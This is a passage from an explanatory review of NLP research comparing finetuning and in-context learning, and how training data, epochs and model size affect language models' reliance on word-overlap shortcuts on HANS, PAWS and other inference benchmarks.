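Mosbach and colleagues compared three checkpoints from each run: the one with the best in-distribution score, the last one, and the one with the best score on HANS itself. The table shows average accuracy on HANS with 16 examples for the checkpoints with the best in-distribution and best HANS scores. It also shows accuracy for in-context learning, which puts the 16 examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The figures combine the reported average for OPT-30B with the reported differences between models, so each could be off by about a point.

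| OPT model | MNLI: in-context (%) | MNLI: finetuned, best MNLI checkpoint (%) | MNLI: finetuned, best HANS checkpoint (%) | RTE: in-context (%) | RTE: finetuned, best RTE checkpoint (%) | RTE: finetuned, best HANS checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 350M | 50 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| 1.3B | 50 | 52 | 55 | 50 | 52 | 53 |
| 2.7B | 50 | 51 | 54 | 50 | 53 | 61 |
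| 6.7B | 51 | 60 | 63 | 50 | 62 | 66 |
| 13B | 53 | 61 | 64 | 53 | 64 | 68 |
| 30B | 57 | 57 | 67 | 61 | 59 | 66 |

For OPT-30B finetuned on MNLI, the choice of checkpoint changes the score by about ten points. With ordinary checkpoint selection, OPT-30B also does worse than the 13-billion-parameter model on both datasets, so larger models don't always do better. Keeping the last checkpoint gave some strong HANS scores after training on RTE but usually poor ones after training on MNLI.

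The main results on adding more data report each model's best HANS score during training, which a user without HANS could not select for. Mosbach and colleagues report the same upward trend when they select checkpoints on in-distribution data. A later result suggests a smaller rise. Boglioni and colleagues, who also selected on in-distribution data, got 59.3% from OPT-30B after 128 MNLI examples, hardly more than the 57% in the table after 16. They used LoRA and only three runs, so the comparison is loose.

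Selecting checkpoints on challenge data can take few labelled examples. Mosbach and colleagues finetuned OPT-13B on three different samples of 128 examples, then scored every checkpoint both on all the HANS pairs and on 50 random ones. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99, and 50 pairs were enough to tell the checkpoints that generalized well from those that didn't.

Fifty labelled pairs can be enough to choose a checkpoint, even though an accuracy of 70% on 50 pairs has a standard error of 6.5 points. Every checkpoint answers the same pairs, so an unusually easy set raises all the scores together and leaves their order largely unchanged. The differences between checkpoints were also large, and in some runs accuracy on HANS changed greatly after about 75 steps. Fifty pairs would be much less useful for choosing between two checkpoints a few points apart. Mosbach and colleagues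 also point out that anyone with many such labelled pairs could put them to better use in training.

These are all average accuracies, without separate scores for supporting and opposing pairs. A model that averages 67% could have a heuristic gap of up to 66 points, so it could still rely a good deal on overlap.

### Finetuning and in-context learning at equal size

When Mosbach and colleagues gave finetuning and in-context learning the same model and 16 examples, most of the advantage that earlier comparisons had found for in-context learning disappeared. Those comparisons had often used GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, for in-context learning and models hundreds of times smaller for finetuning. With ordinary checkpoint selection, finetuned models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 8 to 12 points higher on HANS than the same models with examples in the prompt. At 30 billion parameters,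 the two methods scored about the same.

Their conclusion that finetuning beats in-context learning for OPT-30B therefore depends on choosing the checkpoint by its HANS accuracy. This gives finetuning a lead of roughly 5 to 10 points on HANS but lowers its accuracy on MNLI. OPT-30B averaged 71.4% on MNLI with examples in the prompt, about 65% when finetuned with ordinary checkpoint selection, and about 61% at the checkpoints that did best on HANS. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a model that "generalizes well" in this experiment may still be weak at the task.

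In-context learning was erratic too. OPT-30B averaged 56.7% on HANS with MNLI examples in the prompt, but its best run reached 72.3%, and only 4 of the 10 runs did well. Results also varied with the prompt's wording and the number of examples, and more examples did not always help. Finetuning can use any amount of data, whereas 32 RTE examples were already too long for OPT's context window.

Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE comparison with Pythia, another family of generative models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Finetuning was significantly better on HANS at most sizes, and accuracy rose sharply between 16 and 128 examples. For OPT on RTE, LoRA gave similar results to training all the weights. A classifier head did worse overall than the prompt, though its results also improved with model size.

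### One pass or six over the full training set

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) finetuned models with classifier heads on all 392,702 MNLI pairs and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS after one epoch and after six. Each figure is the median of six runs with different random seeds and, in most cases, two learning rates.

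| Model | Epochs | MNLI (%) | Supporting (%) | Opposing (%) | Average (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 | 21.2 |
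| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 7.2 |

MNLI accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points between the first and sixth epochs, while the gap shrank by 11 to 75 points. An ordinary test set would therefore not have revealed this improvement, just as it does not reveal the original damage.

The gap fell most for BERT-base, from 93.7 to 18.5 points, but the model's average accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%. Its accuracy rose by 40 points on opposing pairs and fell by 35 points on supporting ones. After six epochs it answered "entailment" less often, but its d′, which measures how well it separates the two kinds of pair, had barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.14. The two RoBERTa models and BERT-large did learn to tell the pairs apart. RoBERTa-base's d′ rose from 1.2 after one epoch to 2.8 after six, with almost no loss of accuracy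 on supporting pairs.

Model size also mattered, though not at every scale. A BERT with only 4 million parameters still had a gap of 94.9 points after six epochs. RoBERTa-large did about as well after one epoch as RoBERTa-base did after six.

The one-epoch results come from checkpoints of six-epoch runs, in which the learning rate falls steadily towards zero. After one epoch, it was still near its peak. A run planned to last one epoch would have ended with a much lower learning rate and might have given a different result, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of passes over the data.

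### Weaker gains on paraphrases and reading comprehension

On PAWS, the same recipe helped much less. RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another pretrained model of the same period, trained on Quora's questions:

| Model | Epochs | QQP (%) | Supporting (%) | Opposing (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 89.4 | 93.7 | 9.3 | 84.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 21.9 | 68.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 89.1 | 95.0 | 19.0 | 76.0 |
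| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 23.9 | 70.9 |
| ELECTRA-base | 1 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 17.5 | 71.8 |
| ELECTRA-base | 6 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 35.1 | 54.4 |
| ELECTRA-large | 1 | 90.8 | 98.4 | 23.9 | 74.5 |
| ELECTRA-large | 6 | 92.5 | 93.7 | 42.0 | 51.7 |

The best of these, ELECTRA-large after six epochs, classified 56.6% of PAWS examples correctly, while always answering "not duplicate" would have scored 71.8%. Larger models weren't consistently better either. After six epochs, RoBERTa-large had a slightly wider gap than RoBERTa-base.

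Bandel and colleagues also wrote a challenge set for reading comprehension, in which a model must decide whether a passage answers a question. Crowdworkers rephrased 365 questions to share most of their content words with the passage, whether or not it contained the answer. The larger model had a smaller gap, but training beyond the first epoch made little difference. ELECTRA-base had a gap of 37.1 points after one epoch and 35.9 after six, and ELECTRA-large had 18.1 and 18.8. ELECTRA-large's gap did fall during the first epoch, from about 22.5 at the halfway point. They take this as a sign that a model can pick up the shortcut very early and begin to drop it before the first epoch ends.

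They suspect that larger models generalize better because pretraining has already made them better at rare cases. To test this, they took 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles, ranked them by the probability several GPT-2 models assigned them, and compared perplexity on the most and least probable fifths. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. From RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large, perplexity fell by 8% on probable sentences (2.4 to 2.2) and by 33% on improbable ones (14.1 to 9.4).

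These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because perplexity can't fall below 1 and was already close to that on the probable sentences. The logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss that pretraining minimises, fell by about 10% and 15%. The experiment also doesn't connect skill with rare sentences to performance on HANS, except that larger models are better at both.

### A possible rise and fall

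RoBERTa-large appears in both the 2021 and the 2022 experiments, and its results on the opposing overlap pairs of HANS could hardly be further apart:

| | Utama and colleagues, K = 512 | Bandel and colleagues, one epoch | Bandel and colleagues, six epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing overlap pairs correct | below 10% | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Training pairs | 1,536 | 392,702 | 392,702 |
| Prediction from | label words | classifier head | classifier head |
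| Pairs per step | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Training steps | 192 per epoch | about 12,300 | about 73,600 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00002 or 0.00003 | 0.00002 or 0.00003 |

Before finetuning, the model's gap was at most 74.8 points. It was above 90 at K = 512 and 18.4 after one epoch on the full dataset. This could mean that reliance on overlap first rises and later falls as training data increases.

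This curve is a hypothesis. It joins points from two studies with different methods, and neither measured RoBERTa-large between 1,536 and 392,702 pairs, a 256-fold difference. The classifier head is unlikely to explain the contrast, because at K = 512 it did slightly worse on HANS than the prompt. The amount of data, the number of steps and the learning rate remain possible causes. A proper test would finetune one model with the same method on, say, 1,500, 5,000, 20,000, 100,000 and all 392,702 pairs. It would also include runs on the small samples with as many steps as on the large ones.

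If the curve exists, its turning point must depend on the pretrained model. After one full pass over MNLI, RoBERTa-base still scored 9.7% on opposing pairs and BERT-base scored 3.6%. One pass over hundreds of thousands of examples was not enough to undo the shortcut in either model.

Zhang and Pavlick come closest to testing intermediate amounts of data, although they were studying synthetic data. They gave Llama-2-7B a classifier head and trained separate copies on 0, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 and 391,722 MNLI pairs, then continued training each copy on up to 73,080 more pairs. Only the copy that had started with 20,000 pairs lost accuracy on HANS while gaining accuracy on MNLI. The copy trained on the full dataset also lost a fair amount on HANS, but its accuracy fluctuated along the way. If reliance on heuristics simply rose and then fell with more data, a model past the turning point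 should keep improving on HANS, and this one did not. The result is only weak evidence against that hypothesis because the additional pairs were partly synthetic.

### Repeating a small sample and repeating the full dataset

Utama and colleagues found that training for more epochs on a small sample did not restore accuracy on opposing pairs, whereas Bandel and colleagues saw large gains from more epochs on all of MNLI. The two findings are compatible if the gains come from rare counterexamples, because more epochs can only help a model learn from examples in its training data. On average, a sample contains 0.06 counterexamples with full overlap at K = 32 and about one at K = 512, while the full dataset contains about 240.

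Even in the full dataset, these pairs have little influence at first. If q is their share of the data, their share of the total loss is

$$\frac{q\,\ell_{\text{counter}}}{q\,\ell_{\text{counter}} + (1-q)\,\ell_{\text{other}}}$$

where each ℓ is an average loss per pair. For MNLI, q is about 0.0006. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a model following the overlap rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 on counterexamples, a loss of 4.6. Early in training it might give the correct label 0.6 on other pairs, a loss of 0.51. The counterexamples then account for 0.6% of the total. Once the model gives the correct label 0.99 on other pairs, their loss is only 0.01 and the counterexamples account for 22%. So the easy pairs teach the rule first, and as they stop contributing to the loss, the exceptions begin to matter.

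In real training, wrongly labelled and ambiguous MNLI pairs also keep a high loss, and non-entailments with high but incomplete overlap probably help as well. Tu and colleagues found some support for the explanation when they removed the non-entailments with the most overlap from MNLI, and most of their pretrained models fell back to about 50% on HANS. Nobody has yet repeated the one-epoch and six-epoch comparison without those pairs.

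The other possibility is that the models trained on small samples had too few training steps. The longest run in the 2021 control had 1,728 steps, about a seventh of the 12,300 steps of 32 pairs in one epoch on the full dataset. Matching that epoch would take about 256 passes over the 1,536 pairs. If a model still failed on opposing pairs after that many passes, the explanation by counterexamples would be much stronger.

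Neither explanation covers the OPT results, since those models improved with at most 128 examples and 160 steps. A weaker model may need to train on exceptions many times before its accuracy on HANS improves, while a stronger one may already represent word order well enough to use it after a few ordinary examples.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Min and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments added meaning graphs to inference data, provide a little evidence that longer training helps. Their text-only BERT-base models averaged 52% on HANS after three epochs of training. In an appendix they report, without figures, that finetuning for more than ten epochs at the same learning rate significantly improved HANS accuracy in all their settings. Some of the gain could come from the models answering "entailment" less often, as most of the gain did for BERT-base after six epochs.

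Larger models do not escape the shortcut when the training set is small. Gao and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on task-level priors, finetuned LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with LoRA on 1,000 MNLI pairs, merging neutral and contradiction into one label. They also tried to tell the models, in words, to avoid the shortcut. One method put a warning in every training prompt not to predict entailment merely because the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. Their own method, contrastive prior steering, computes the loss on each pair three times: with no added text (L₀), with the warning (L₊), and with an instruction to follow the shortcut (L₋). It then minimises

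$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_+ - \gamma L_-)$$

with γ set to 0.1 and λ between 0.3 and 1. Training thus makes the correct label more likely after the warning and less likely after the bad advice. The test prompts contained neither text.

| Model | Training | MNLI (%) | HANS supporting (%) | HANS opposing (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 | 60.7 |
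| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Warning in prompt | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 | 56.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Contrastive | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Warning in prompt | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 | 56.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Contrastive | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 | 48.7 |

With ordinary finetuning, these models average 69.6% and 72.2% on HANS, compared with 54.8% for RoBERTa-large at K = 512, which had somewhat more data. The newer, larger models do better but still accept more than half of the false entailments. Even with the contrastive method, which explicitly states the shortcut during training, they accept about half.

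Much of the remaining error seems to come from a biased cut-off. After ordinary finetuning, d′ is about 2.8 for LLaMA and 2.3 for Qwen, compared with 0.78 for RoBERTa-large after 48 MNLI pairs. With an unbiased cut-off, LLaMA and Qwen could get roughly 90% of HANS right, though d′ is unreliable when accuracies are this close to 100%.

The 92.4% for RoBERTa-large trained on all of MNLI and the 39.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 pairs are not directly comparable, because the first covers only the lexical overlap part of HANS and the second covers all three parts. The other two parts can be harder. The BERT-base models of Ravuru and Srivastava got 9.5% right on pairs that oppose the lexical overlap heuristic, but only 1.4% for the subsequence heuristic and 5.3% for the constituent heuristic. Tu and colleagues' RoBERTa-large, also trained on all of MNLI, averaged 77.1% over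 all of HANS, well below the 96.0% that Bandel and colleagues report for the overlap part alone.

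## Finetuning generative models compared with prompting them

Users of recent generative models can skip finetuning and describe the task in a prompt instead, perhaps with a few solved examples. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) measured what these users would gain and lose by finetuning. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Cohere's Command R on 10,000 SNLI pairs, using each company's default settings and averaging five runs. They also report scores before finetuning for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini.

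GPT-4o-mini and Gemini both improved on SNLI and got worse on a group of six challenging out-of-distribution sets. On five easier sets, GPT-4o-mini got worse and Gemini got better.

| Test set | GPT-4o-mini, before → after (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 85.0 → 92.5 | 82.4 → 92.6 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 77.0 → 66.0 | 79.7 → 72.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 63.9 → 58.1 | 71.5 → 64.1 |
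| ANLI, round 3 | 58.3 → 55.4 | 67.1 → 61.5 |
| COPA-NLI | 63.6 → 56.2 | 92.3 → 75.8 |
| INLI, implied entailments | 60.8 → 61.4 | 85.1 → 58.8 |
| WANLI | 64.9 → 60.6 | 65.4 → 62.6 |
| **Mean of the challenging sets** | 64.8 → 59.6 | 76.9 → 65.9 |
| MNLI, training genres | 84.6 → 86.9 | 83.2 → 88.3 |
| MNLI, other genres | 85.1 → 87.2 | 82.5 → 88.5 |
| FEVER-NLI (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 73.5 → 71.2 | 72.9 → 71.6 |
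| SciTail | 84.6 → 72.6 | 72.6 → 73.4 |
| INLI, other pairs | 87.3 → 80.2 | 84.6 → 85.1 |
| **Mean of the easier sets** | 83.0 → 79.6 | 79.2 → 81.4 |

A few sets account for much of the change in each mean. COPA-NLI and the implied entailments make up about two thirds of Gemini's loss on the challenging sets. SciTail makes up about 70% of GPT-4o-mini's loss on the easier sets. Both models improved on MNLI, which crowdworkers wrote in much the same way as SNLI.

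Even after these losses, the generative models did better than older models. RoBERTa-large, finetuned on all of SNLI, averaged 42.6% on the challenging sets, 17 points below the finetuned GPT-4o-mini. ANLI exaggerates this lead, because people wrote its later rounds to fool RoBERTa models. On WANLI, the lead is 4 points.

### Examples and reasoning in the prompt

The scores from before finetuning are few-shot, not zero-shot, and come from a single run. Each prompt contained three solved examples with step-by-step reasoning, so the model reasoned before answering, whereas the finetuned models gave only a label. The comparison therefore combines the effects of changing the weights, removing the examples and removing the reasoning.

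Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, provide a way to estimate how much the reasoning matters. They tested the same version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on ANLI with eight solved examples in the prompt, once with labels only and once with explanations. These are averages over the three rounds:

| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Reasons before answering | ANLI (%) |
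|---|---|---|
| Three examples in the prompt (Stacey and colleagues) | Yes | 72.8 |
| Eight examples in the prompt (Honda and Oka) | Yes | 68.3 |
| Eight examples in the prompt (Honda and Oka) | No | 63.5 |
| Finetuned on 10,000 SNLI pairs (Stacey and colleagues) | No | 66.1 |

Among the versions that answer directly, the finetuned model scores higher in every round. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different prompts and different samples of test pairs, and their two results with reasoning differ by 4.5 points. But the eight examples came from ANLI's own training data, which should have favoured prompting.

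Honda and Oka found that telling GPT-4o, a larger relative of GPT-4o-mini, to think step by step raised its accuracy on ANLI by about 4 points. GPT-4o-mini lost 6.6 points on ANLI after finetuning, so much of that loss could come from answering without reasoning. No similar check exists for COPA-NLI or the implied entailments, where Gemini lost the most.

Stacey and colleagues also finetuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 arithmetic word problems. Accuracy on similar problems rose from 29.0% to 49.1%, and average accuracy on seven out-of-distribution mathematics sets rose from 15.9% to 19.1%. Nearly all of the out-of-distribution gain came from MinervaMath, so finetuning appears to have left accuracy on the other six sets roughly unchanged. The low scores suggest that the model answered without written reasoning both before and after finetuning.

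### How the choice of sets affects the result

Stacey and colleagues called a set challenging if the finetuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. This rule biases the results towards showing that finetuning hurts performance on challenging sets, because a set is more likely to qualify if finetuning lowers the score on it a lot. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 77.0% on ANLI round 1 before finetuning, so that set would have counted as easy if they had applied the rule to the earlier scores.

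Moving that one set changes GPT-4o-mini's average loss to 4.0 points on the challenging sets and 4.7 points on the easier ones, so its loss is no longer larger on the challenging sets. The choice of sets is less of a problem for Gemini, because its scores did not determine the groups. Without ANLI round 1, Gemini's loss on the challenging sets is 11.7 points.

The average over all eleven sets does not depend on how they are grouped. It falls from 73.1% to 68.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 77.9% to 72.9% for Gemini, a loss of four to five points in this comparison, whatever the cause.

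### Why lower accuracy need not mean more reliance on overlap

None of the eleven sets is HANS or PAWS, and the results do not separate examples that support the overlap shortcut from those that oppose it. Some of the losses go in the opposite direction from what the shortcut would produce.

The clearest case is the set of implied entailments. In one pair, the premise describes whispers following Mrs. Lopez down the street as she throws an empty bag onto her littered lawn, and the hypothesis says that her neighbours dislike how she neglects her property. Every pair in this set is an entailment, so Gemini's drop in accuracy from 85.1% to 58.8% means that it rejected many more valid inferences. Gemini may have learned SNLI's strict standard, under which a hypothesis must be definitely true. It may also have learned to tend to reject hypotheses with words that aren't in the premise, as BERT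 and RoBERTa did in Rajaee and colleagues' experiments.

COPA-NLI is closer to a test of word order. A typical premise is "The item was packaged in bubble wrap", and the hypothesis says that "It was fragile" is a more likely cause than "It was small". Stacey and colleagues included each pair twice, the second time with the causes swapped and the label reversed. A model that ignores word order gives both versions the same answer and scores 50%. The finetuned GPT-4o-mini scored 56.2%, and a version finetuned on MNLI scored 50.1%. A model that always gave the same answer would also score 50%, and the earlier prompts allowed reasoning, so these results are only suggestive.

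Performance after finetuning also depends a lot on the training data. The version trained on MNLI scored 85.6% on SciTail, slightly above the 84.6% from before finetuning, whereas the version trained on SNLI scored 72.6%. But the MNLI version scored only 47.1% on the implied entailments.

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) measures reliance on shortcuts more directly. It finetuned three Llama models on text-classification datasets containing shortcuts, such as a writing style associated with one label, and compared their scores on ordinary test sets and on "anti-test" sets where the shortcut fails. All three models scored lower on the anti-test sets, though they were more robust than smaller language models. Greater size did not always help, since Llama 2 13B was less robust than the 7B model to a style shortcut in Yelp reviews. The shortcuts had less effect when the data contained fewer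 of them.

### More training pairs

In an appendix, Stacey and colleagues varied the number of SNLI pairs:

| GPT-4o-mini | SNLI (%) | Challenging sets (%) | Easier sets (%) | SciTail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples in the prompt | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| Finetuned on 5,000 pairs | 92.2 | 59.7 | 81.0 | 76.5 |
| Finetuned on 10,000 pairs | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 | 72.6 |
| Finetuned on 20,000 pairs | 92.8 | 59.6 | 79.2 | 69.7 |

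With more data, SNLI accuracy rises slightly and robustness does not improve, though the caption above these results wrongly reports better robustness and worse SNLI accuracy. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy on the challenging sets occurs by 5,000 pairs, and quadrupling the data adds almost nothing to it. Accuracy on the easier sets keeps falling, mainly because of SciTail.

The smallest training set here, 5,000 pairs, has about 1,670 examples per label, more than three times as many as the largest sample Utama and colleagues studied. If the loss grows gradually as labelled examples are added, it must do so below 5,000 pairs, where GPT-4o-mini was not tested. A loss of the same size at 5,000 and 20,000 pairs would also be consistent with the switch to direct answers causing it, rather than the training data.

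### Better training pairs

Customers of these companies can choose the training data, but they cannot add a weight penalty or freeze layers because the finetuning service controls the training procedure. Stacey and colleagues kept the total at 10,000 pairs and replaced up to 500 pairs per label. Training GPT-4o-mini on the 10,000 pairs cost about $5.

Their best way of selecting human-written pairs, uncertainty sampling, starts with a model already finetuned on the original sample. It then looks for other SNLI pairs on which that model's label probabilities have the highest entropy:

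$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, while 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 have an entropy of 0.94. The method would choose the pair with the second set of probabilities. Other methods had the model rate each pair's difficulty from 1 to 10, picked pairs that the model got wrong, or joined three hypotheses about the same premise into one.

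They also had the models write new pairs. The simple version has a premise and a hypothesis of one sentence each. In the long and complex version, the premise has four sentences and the hypothesis relates to more than one of them. For example, a prompt asks for a sentence that contradicts one part of the premise and mentions something related to another part without contradicting it. To reduce labelling errors, they kept a pair only if the model gave it the same label all eight times.

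| Model and training data | Challenging sets (%) | Share of the loss recovered | Easier sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary sample | 59.6 | – | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, uncertain pairs | 61.1 | 28% | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, joined hypotheses | 60.8 | 22% | 78.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, pairs rated difficult | 60.5 | 16% | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, misclassified pairs | 59.4 | none | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short and simple new pairs | 58.8 | none | 83.3 |
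| GPT-4o-mini, long and complex new pairs | 60.9 | 24% | 82.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ordinary sample | 65.9 | – | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, long and complex new pairs | 68.7 | 26% | 83.5 |

No method recovered even a third of the loss on the challenging sets. Simple new pairs brought GPT-4o-mini back to its earlier level on the easier sets, and complex pairs recovered about three quarters of the loss there. Command R did not benefit in the same way. Complex pairs lowered its accuracy on the challenging sets from 59.5% to 58.2%, even though GPT-4o-mini had generated them.

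The table overstates the gain from uncertainty sampling. With 20 runs instead of five, the gain shrank from 1.45 to 0.94 points, or 18% of the loss, though it became statistically significant. About four fifths of that smaller gain came from COPA-NLI. On four of the other five challenging sets, accuracy rose by half a point or less, or fell.

Wrong labels limit how much such selection can help. When one of the researchers checked 50 pairs from each method, 54% of the misclassified pairs and 24% of the uncertain ones seemed to have the wrong label, compared with 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs. Replacing 1,000 or 1,500 pairs per label with uncertain ones also worked less well on the challenging sets than replacing 500.

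### Learning new facts

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini could already do natural language inference, and may have seen SNLI or some of the test sets in training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) instead studied how far a model can generalize from new information. They used invented facts, on which the pretrained model scored near chance. They either finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of statements or put the statements in its prompt, then asked it to choose among possible answers.

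One of their datasets uses the same kind of sentence as the Scramble Test. It has 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples. The model must then decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Another dataset has 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp. On both datasets, the model did better when the statements were in the prompt than when it was finetuned on them. The model finetuned on the syllogisms did make some correct inferences, perhaps because simple word associations lead to the right conclusion for certain forms of syllogism.

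The difference was largest on 3,600 statements about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the training text always put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given the description, the model had to choose the right name from four options. It was nearly always right with the whole dataset in the prompt but almost never right after finetuning, although random guessing would score 25%.

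Missing knowledge alone would not produce a score that far below chance. The training data also included other celebrities whose names sometimes came after the description, and the finetuned model always favored names it had seen in that position, whatever the description. It had learned a surface regularity of the training text, which an ordinary test with the name first would not have exposed.

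Prompting was not always better. On a larger dataset about a hierarchy of 110 renamed categories, finetuning produced some correct reversals, probably because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. Neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the training text. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did better on syllogisms after finetuning than with the documents in its prompt. The researchers also had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training text, and added these to the finetuning data. This often made finetuning as good as prompting or better, much as adding sentences with subject and object swapped improved BERT on HANS.

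### Learning an artificial language

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage for prompting. They taught artificial languages to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Each language consists of strings of digits, which a grammar generates by expanding symbols in stages. For example, one symbol expands to "3 1" or "1 2 3", another expands to "8 7" or "9 8 7", and higher rules determine the order of these pieces. Each model received between 1 and 1,024 strings, either for finetuning or, as far as the context window allowed, in its prompt.

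They measured whether a model finds grammatical strings more probable than the same kind of string with one digit added, removed or replaced. The score is

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{loss on a grammatical string} < \text{loss on an ungrammatical one})$$

for a randomly chosen string of each kind. Suppose two grammatical strings have losses of 1.0 and 1.4 and two ungrammatical ones have losses of 1.2 and 1.6. The grammatical string has the lower loss in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Like d′, this score doesn't depend on a cut-off.

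On new strings from the same language, finetuning worked better than prompting for most models. With finetuning, every model eventually exceeded 0.99, for example after 512 strings. Prompting with up to 32 strings gave averages from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. When both methods used the same number of strings, prompting came close to finetuning only in some models, such as Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

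For the out-of-distribution test, Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five rules of the grammar, for example replacing "1 2 3" with "1 3 2". Finetuning lost its advantage, and the two methods did about equally well. Both did well only on the language with one changed rule. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend prompting for out-of-distribution languages, arguing that it leaves the model's general knowledge intact, but their experiment did not measure that benefit.

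When they repeated the comparison on MNLI, finetuning was better both on the genres in the training examples and on other genres. But changing the genre is a weak test of whether a model relies on shortcuts, because crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses the same way for every genre. Word overlap therefore probably predicts the label about equally well in all of them.

### Why the answers differ

The three comparisons ask different things of a model:

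| Study | In the prompt | For finetuning | Could the model do the task already? | Out-of-distribution test | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacey and colleagues | 3 examples with reasoning | 10,000 SNLI pairs | Yes | Other inference datasets | Prompting on hard sets, mixed on easier ones |
| Lampinen and colleagues | The training statements | The same statements | No | Reversed or combined facts | Mostly prompting |
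| Ghosh and colleagues | Sample strings | The same strings | No | A changed grammar | About equal |

Only the SNLI experiment bears on whether finetuning damages an existing skill, because in the other two the model starts with almost no knowledge of the material. Those two measure how flexibly the model can use what it learns.

Testing whether a model can reverse a fact also favours prompting in a way that natural language inference does not. When the statement is in the prompt, the model can use both names as it answers. After finetuning, it has to retrieve the fact from its weights, and training may have made the fact accessible in only one direction. In natural language inference, the input contains both sentences whichever method is used. A failure to reverse stored facts is therefore weak evidence about whether a model finetuned on MNLI can tell who chased whom.

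The amount of training matters too. Ghosh and colleagues point out that several earlier studies favouring prompting had finetuned for only one to five epochs, while some favouring finetuning had given the two methods different models or numbers of examples. Ghosh and colleagues trained for 50 epochs and used the best epoch. Mosbach and colleagues had used the same model and number of examples for both methods in their tests on HANS.

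### Shortcuts learned from the prompt

Even when its weights are unchanged, a model can pick up misleading patterns from the examples in its prompt. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) tested this by inserting artificial patterns into the labelled examples, so that a pattern always accompanied a certain label. The models used these patterns.

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, did the same with sentence constructions from HANS. Its prompts contained 16 examples in which a construction appeared with only one label. GPT-3.5 was more easily misled than GPT-4. With so few examples, a user could create such a correlation by accident. If eight entailment examples all happened to be passive sentences, that would be enough to suggest that passives are entailments, the reverse of what BERT learned from McCoy and colleagues' extra pairs.

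Examples can lower accuracy even when they contain no planted pattern. In another test from *DecodingTrust*, GPT-3.5 answered 73.5% of multiple-choice news questions correctly without examples and 63.6% after five solved questions about machine learning. It declined to answer about equally often in both cases, so refusals do not explain the drop. GPT-4's accuracy fell less, from 77.4% to 74.7%.

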